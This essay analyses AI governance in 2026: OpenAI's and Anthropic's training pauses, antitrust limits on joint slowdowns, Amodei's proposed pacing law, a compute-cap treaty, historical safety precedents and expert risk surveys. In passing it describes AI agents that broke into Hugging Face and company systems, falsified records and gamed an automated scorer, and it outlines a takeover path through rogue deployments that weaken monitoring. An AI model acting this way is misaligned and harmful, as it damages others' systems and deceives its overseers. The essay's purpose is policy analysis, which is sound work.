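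Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence on the others when it leads, but that to lead it has to build more powerful AI, which speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, despite many mistakes, and says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. His belief can't really be tested, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. Even a safety practice that spreads to every competitor could increase the overall risk of catastrophe if it came with a year's acceleration of the field.

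### Less flattering explanations

Companies gain from looking responsible, so we should ask how much of this behaviour has other causes.

Yicai reported that some people online saw OpenAI's August pause as fashionable marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. From outside, a safety pause and a failing run look much the same. There is some evidence that the worry was real. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the laboratories were concerned because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). But OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff around the same time. The September pause is harder to explain as marketing, because it drew attention to a new escape and,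 as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted, it was the company's second pause in three months.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to list has a strong reason to avoid another break-in, which could frighten investors and bring lawsuits. This could make it more careful, which would benefit the public even if the motive were purely commercial. But shareholders may also punish delay. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

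The timing of Anthropic's announcement that it would delay training its latest model is a small point in its favour. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. It announced the delay eleven days later. If it had wanted a reputation for caution to help sell the shares, it would have done better to announce the delay before the offering. A less kind reading is that it waited to tell investors about the delay until they had bought the shares.

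The leading company may also want a general slowdown because it would preserve its lead. If everyone waits six weeks, a company that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals to rivals but even more to the leader. This is a good reason to examine his proposals for legislation closely. But the wish to preserve a lead doesn't explain why Anthropic imposed a delay only on itself, which shortens a lead, or why OpenAI slowed down when it was behind.

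By November, Anthropic may have had less to lose by delaying. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and that Chinese developers were falling further behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic slowed down when it could expect to lose little, which is close to what it promised in its February policy and to what the trust game predicts. That isn't discreditable, but it makes the delay weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a reckless competitor a month behind.

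### How large a cost, and for how long

OpenAI gave up some speed when its main rival wouldn't, so the strongest form of the objection, that no company will give up anything unless its rivals do, is false. This example doesn't refute a weaker form, that companies will make only sacrifices that are small compared with their lead or that last only while an accident is recent.

OpenAI's two pauses totaled at most 25 days, and neither stopped all of its work. Anthropic has delayed one stage of one model by at least six weeks. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time. In Gan's illustrative model, the pace that would be best for the laboratories as a group takes 51 months longer than racing, which is about 37 times six weeks.

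A fixed delay may be the wrong measure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause but argued that pacing should mean taking as long as a laboratory needs to meet a safety standard. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run until it had better evidence was closer to this than its two-week pause was. An open-ended delay is a harder promise to keep, because the company can't know in advance how long it will last.

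OpenAI's monitoring is the most expensive measure with no announced end. It has been in place only since August. It offsets part of its expense by protecting OpenAI's own systems, since the company's agents had broken into those as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep the monitoring even if its rivals don't do the same.

With these steps, each company slowed, monitored or restricted the kind of agent it was already building. Neither replaced it with a different kind, which adopting Scientist AI would require, and a few weeks' delay is poor evidence that a company would accept such a change. Amodei doesn't expect companies to find the extra year or two by themselves. After embedded evaluators, his plan calls for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, which in some cases would need government support to be legal, and then for governments to reach an agreement.

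## Whether laws and agreements can relieve the pressure

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. A binding rule reduces this danger by slowing the rival too. If a law makes every developer spend two months testing each new model, every model reaches customers two months later and nobody gets ahead by skipping the tests. In the two-company game, a ban on fast work would leave both companies better off than racing, so both could sensibly campaign for it. The burden isn't perfectly equal, because the same tests are harder for a small company to afford.

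A rule relieves the pressure only among the companies it covers. If a US rule makes American developers wait two months, they still lose two months to Chinese ones. Somebody also has to detect violations, because a company that suspects its rivals of secretly breaking the rule will again see obeying it as slowing down alone.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Rival companies could try to bind one another by contract, but competition law makes this risky because competitors that agree to sell less, or to sell later, are doing what a cartel does. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a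 doubtful claim gives company lawyers a reason to advise against a joint delay.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption that covered any joint delay would also cover a delay meant to protect profits.

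Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from collusion. That seems right for sharing a method of detecting rogue agents, but is much less clear for an agreement to postpone a release, the kind of cooperation that would ease the race.

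A law requiring companies to wait avoids the problem of rivals making agreements with each other, and takes the decision away from the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and doubts that the industry should police itself.

### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

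1. Risk assessment. A company assesses the dangers each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every company that the law covers must admit them.
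4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing. A company may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

It matters whether a law covers training and internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A law triggered by release would not have covered them.

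Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions and also agrees that lawsuits alone won't keep AI safe. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to consider only a tenth of the harm.

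### How anyone would check

An inspector must check something different for each of these rules. The table also includes a limit on the computing power companies devote to AI research. The AI Futures Project prefers this limit to thresholds based on capability.

| Rule | What an inspector would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whether the company filed it and reported known incidents | A poor assessment can look complete |
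| Outside testing | The model's behaviour in tests | The model may recognise the test |
| Power to block | Public releases, and company records of internal use | Nobody can yet measure the risk precisely |
| Waiting period | Logs showing which model worked on which project | A company could improve its models in many small steps |
| Limit on research computing | Chips, power use and declared jobs | Agents doing research look much like agents serving customers |

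A legislature could pass all of this before anyone knows how to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for regulation, which was most specific about preventing states from passing their own laws and much less specific about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would make the assessments.

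Embedded evaluators could help enforce most of the other rules, since they can read the logs. However, Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors made his original proposal sound stronger than it was. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), retelling a CNBC story, quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar who heads the University of Wyoming's law school. She explains that examiners inside a large American bank can order it to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out its managers or, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed in September could only investigate and report. Hill thinks they would look much like an internal compliance department if the company also chose them and could ignore them.

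The November outline addresses part of this objection, because an evaluator who found a serious problem could take it to an agency with the power to block the model. The law would still have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluators. Hill adds that bank supervisors, despite their powers, have failed to prevent major collapses and have often grown too close to the banks.

The waiting period is also ambiguous. Anthropic's 14-day version, as Parekh describes it, still allows the new model to do safety and security work, some of which also makes models more capable. For example, a better way to detect an agent's mistakes is also a better training signal. An inspector would therefore have to determine both which model worked on a project and what the project was for.

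Even with perfect compliance, the wait might not delay automation much. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two and four weeks. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could lengthen over time.

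### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for stopping progress towards superintelligence is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt this progress, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

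The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, at the site. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many, and several companies have already trained models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

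To enforce the limit, governments would track the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would register their clusters within 120 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could watch power use and heat, install cameras, and rerun a sample of declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one.

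Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, while clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Fortunately, a small cluster is also slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in *t* years, where

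*3ᵗ = 100, so t ≈ 4.2.*

With more efficient training, a job that takes two years on the small cluster today could take a week, so the treaty also bans research into such improvements. This ban is its most intrusive part and the hardest to verify. Inspectors would interview people in the field and keep track of where they work, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, by the researchers' estimate, so monitoring them isn't hopeless. But a handful of people working on a new idea with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

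The draft's rules for inspecting suspicious sites are also weak. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence services would still watch each other, but a treaty that depends on distrustful parties being able to check each other should probably not let them refuse inspections.

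Delay has also made the treaty harder to enforce. In 2025, its drafters could focus on training because existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that once models could contribute more, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were doing, which is much harder. According to Amodei, models reached that point in 2026.

### The dispute over stopping

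Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop developing it if the company ever stopped believing it could be built safely.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would give the two countries more time and show China that the United States is serious, and they would then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even a large slowdown would be inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares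 the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. The comparison omits competing developers, who are Amodei's main reason for not stopping.

Amodei's argument about authoritarian states works against an American halt that China ignores, but not against one that both countries observe and can verify, because China would have stopped too. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether verification is possible. His other two arguments apply to any halt. A long one, for example, would delay new medicines, and people they might have cured would die. Scher and colleagues accept that harm, and admit that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They think unchecked development is more dangerous in both respects.

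The two sides also disagree about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international deal will probably be necessary. Amodei seems to think much less time would be enough, and has put the useful delay at a year or two. But Parekh reports that Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Even the delay Amodei prefers would use up that lead, unless tighter export controls on chips widened it or China also slowed down. His plan includes both, though the November essay says little about China beyond the export controls. A domestic law could impose a waiting period that delays companies by a few months, since that fits easily within the lead, but it can achieve less if safety requires a longer delay.

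Whether a treaty is feasible depends mostly on politics. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and propose starting with smaller measures that build confidence. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei welcomed one such measure, a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other.

### What governments did in 2026

In June, the White House ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted the order to require testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could already block a model through export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned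 on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The episode shows that a government can be willing to stop a leading company, at least for 19 days. But without published standards, companies can't know in advance what would get a model blocked, so the government's power to block models gives them little reason to build safer ones. This is why Amodei asks for a well-defined process.

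In September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on what they called "Super Intelligence". Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) explains that it creates no binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord puts no pressure on a company that breaks it, so it does little to help a company worried about a less careful rival. That same week, Trump rejected calls to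 work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

California and New York have gone further. They already require leading developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying its law to affect AI governance around the world. Because these laws mainly require openness, they expose careless companies without stopping them.

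The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover AI that helps to keep electricity supplies safe, so they would probably apply to the agent in the grid example. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

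On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. So far, the proposal only lists these subjects and has no inspectors.

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are easy to make and don't commit China to anything, but they are some evidence against the view that Chinese leaders would never discuss a slowdown. An American government could test them with little effort by making an offer.

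### Whether careful organisations can prevent accidents

Rules help only if the companies that follow them can run dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that they can in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

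Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal", meaning that we should expect them, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves no time to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. The two features also require opposite kinds of management, because people on the spot need to improvise when a system is complex, but everyone needs to follow central instructions at once when it is tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could keep airlines and make them safer.

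A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that rarely had disasters, though under Perrow's theory they should have had them often. They found that on American aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor could halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Crews trained constantly, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and commanders praised people who reported their own mistakes. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

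The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's better. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but the archives contained many narrow escapes. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and signalled nuclear-armed aircraft to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan also concluded that organisations tend to hide or forget the near misses they should learn from.

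The attack on Hugging Face fits both theories. It was Perrow's kind of accident because nobody had planned for the agents to interact through a message board, and discoveries spread through it within hours. It also fits the Berkeley group's theory, because a crew trained like an aircraft carrier's might have stopped the test when the June alert came. But the organisations that the group admired had two advantages that AI companies lack: they had operated similar equipment for decades, and they didn't lose customers to competitors if they paused. A law can't supply decades of experience, but it can protect employees who report mistakes, and it can reduce the risk of losing customers during a pause by requiring rivals to pause in the same circumstances.

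### Where restraint has worked, and where it hasn't

Scher and colleagues observe that a precedent shows governments can adopt a measure, but not that the measure will work for AI. It is more useful to ask why restraint was possible in each case.

Airlines show that a competitive industry can become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, of MIT, calculated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Crashes are hard to hide, flight recorders help investigators explain them, and regulators can require every airline to make the same repair. Airlines also lose customers when they crash. AI agents' logs can serve the same purpose as flight recorders if someone keeps and reads them. But airlines learned from hundreds of fatal accidents, each of which did limited damage. AI developers could learn from small incidents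 in the same way, but not from a permanent loss of control.

Competition can also weaken a good regulatory system. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and the American regulator left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Any law that lets AI companies choose their own evaluators could carry a similar risk.

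Nuclear power is easy to inspect because reactors are large, few and fixed in place. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras. Stricter rules after Three Mile Island helped to make new American reactors very expensive. Regulation hasn't prevented every accident. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami caused a common-cause failure by flooding the backup generators and other equipment at the same time, and Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The largest AI data centres are as large and visible as reactors, but trained models are harder to track because anyone who steals one can copy it in hours.

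Inspection has limited the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. These extra nuclear powers are dangerous, but the world has so far survived them. Scher and colleagues think it might not survive a single superintelligence, in which case a treaty on AI would have to prevent even one from being built.

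In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference the next year, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions and to keep avoiding the most dangerous experiments. The suspension held, but it lasted less than a year and few people stood to lose money. Most of the researchers worked in public institutions, and in the United States the government agency that funded much of their work soon made the precautions a condition of its grants. Paul Berg, who helped organise the conference, later wrote that such an agreement would be harder now that many scientists work for companies. The same difficulty applies to AI research, where many scientists work for companies and far more money is involved.

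The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. A small number of companies made most of these chemicals, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

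AI's supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Governments could deny chips to countries that refused to join a treaty, but AI still has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals. If researchers built a safe design that did the same work at a similar price, a ban on dangerous designs would be much easier to accept, so technical research and treaties can support each other.

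A treaty without inspection can be broken in secret for years, as the Biological Weapons Convention was. It came into force in 1975 with no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to administer it, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists began to defect in 1989. A biological laboratory needs little space and looks much the same whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon.

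Large training runs are easier to detect than research into better algorithms, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A treaty could therefore control the training of large models fairly well at first, but it would depend increasingly on defectors and whistleblowers as secret research reduced the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

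## What experts and forecasting models expect

Researchers have no data on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and precedents from other technologies are only a rough guide. They have therefore asked experts for estimates, and one group has modelled how much time particular measures would gain.

### The Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and written reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others, and the written reasons help clear up disagreements that are only about what a question means. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and 214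 people completed all three.

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies that build the most advanced AI. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. For example, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 68 in competition between developers.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The experts did this once on the assumption that existing practices continue, and again on the assumption that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are the average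 chances they gave of a catastrophe:

| Risk | Existing practices | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment comes closest to covering loss of control, which was not a separate category. It includes AI systems that deceive people or seek power in pursuit of their own goals. Some of the risk also falls under dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself.

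Saeri and colleagues report the experts' final ratings but not how much those ratings changed between rounds, so we can't tell whether reading one another's reasons brought the experts closer together. They still disagreed considerably at the end, especially about how likely the worst outcomes were.

The experts thought mitigation would make every risk less severe, and it more than halved their estimate for competition, to 7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the objection that competition will defeat safe design, because the experts had to assume that companies and governments make an effort, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not. The 7% is therefore the danger that remains after much of the problem has been solved.

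The researchers didn't ask which measures would work, and they deliberately kept their description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined a testing law and another a treaty. In written comments on misalignment, several experts doubted that current approaches were enough, and one expected them to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Others found the risk implausible because they thought present systems had no goals of their own.

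A 9% chance of catastrophe within five years is far too high to count as prevention. But the study sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe, because a financial loss of $100 billion qualifies even if nobody dies. The 24 risks also overlap, so we can't add up their probabilities.

### Why other surveys give different numbers

A panel of experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, was far less worried. Its members gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by the middle of the century, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The Delphi experts' estimate for misalignment alone, under existing practices, is more than 50 times the panel's estimate for 2030.

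These gaps arise partly because studies define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues point out that earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths rather than one million, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The gaps also arise because specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. The specialists may know more, or they may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

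Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at about 50%, on average. When AI researchers answered nearly the same question in 2023, their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. AI advanced a great deal between the surveys, and the wording differed slightly, but the attendees were also not a random sample, since they had chosen to go to an event about AI and extinction.

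Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see systems that outsiders don't, but people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join such a company.

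Some surveys measure whether people find the risk acceptable instead of how large they think it is. People can agree that a risk is too great without agreeing on its probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the American national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI.

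### What individual experts predict

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's reason was the speed of AI's progress, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

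*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects his estimate and two others, which are hard to compare because they have different deadlines and conditions:

| Person | Chance of human extinction | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
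| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

If the risk is the same each year, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% in three years is about 33% a year. But Hubinger and Williams may disagree less than these rates suggest, because Hubinger's figure presumably allows for the possibility that governments act.

Other experts gave warnings without numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

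Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to him an earlier estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The two positions are compatible, because someone can believe that people could avoid a disaster and still doubt that they will.

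Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. That is somewhat harsh, since Amodei explains which choices matter. But he shows only that good choices would reduce the risk, not that they would reduce it enough to make it "very small". Lifland doubts that good choices could reduce it that much without many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, but just as misaligned, might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was describing what agents could do if they remained misaligned, and better training or containment could prevent it. Damage on that scale would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if nobody died.

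Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of that attack, considers it more than halfway from the reward hacking of early 2026 to a full AI takeover. In late August, she expected that leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, but she did not predict a takeover in that time. A takeover would also require the hidden agents to weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gain control of more of its work, while governments come to depend on the same systems.

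Each step is plausible, and the July agents had already cooperated on a large scale and falsified records. But "halfway" is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are. Those steps would require strategy and stealth, and METR's audit had found agents weak at both.

The sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan drew nearly the opposite lesson from the attack, that clumsy agents will give people warning before a catastrophe. Cotra replies, in effect, that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and might have hidden far better if they had been trying to fool people. Researchers could test whether agents are getting better at hiding faster than investigators are getting better at finding them.

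Franzen (2026), a technology journalist who says he is not an AI researcher, makes a more general case for scepticism in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would also have other powerful AI systems on their side. He worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. The first argument is weak because a system can understand what people value without caring about it. The second is better, but it assumes that developers have made at least some of those systems safe and that the same fault doesn't affect them all.

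### How much time a delay would buy

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate what particular safety measures would achieve. It uses a computer model of AI progress in which AI does a growing share of AI research, so progress speeds up. Lifland adds a restriction to the model and measures how much it delays certain milestones. One is an AI that matches top human researchers and so fully automates AI research. A later one is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

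This is the source of the earlier estimates for waiting periods. A 60- to 90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks, so the delay is roughly one waiting period. For white-collar work, the delay is nearly twice as long, probably because the restriction has had longer to take effect.

Häggström makes a simpler estimate for the 14-day wait. He supposes that Claude needs six more generations to reach the level of ability that worries him, so the waits would total 84 days. That is three times the four weeks that Lifland estimates for white-collar work, though the two milestones may differ. A company that keeps working with its previous model during each wait will lose less than 14 days each time.

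Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Unlike a waiting period, the delay happens once, and research continues in the meantime. Amodei called the measure "very substantial" for his company's competitive position, but it might gain society less than 1% of the extra year that he thinks would be useful. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model safer, a benefit the estimate doesn't include.

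All these medians are very uncertain. The one for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, so the delay would be shorter if companies could exempt such improvements. The AI Futures Project favours a pause in AI research, so a finding that milder measures gain little time helps its case. But it published an example that readers can explore, and it supports the waiting period as a first step. More importantly, there is no real case to compare the model with, because nobody has yet fully automated AI research.

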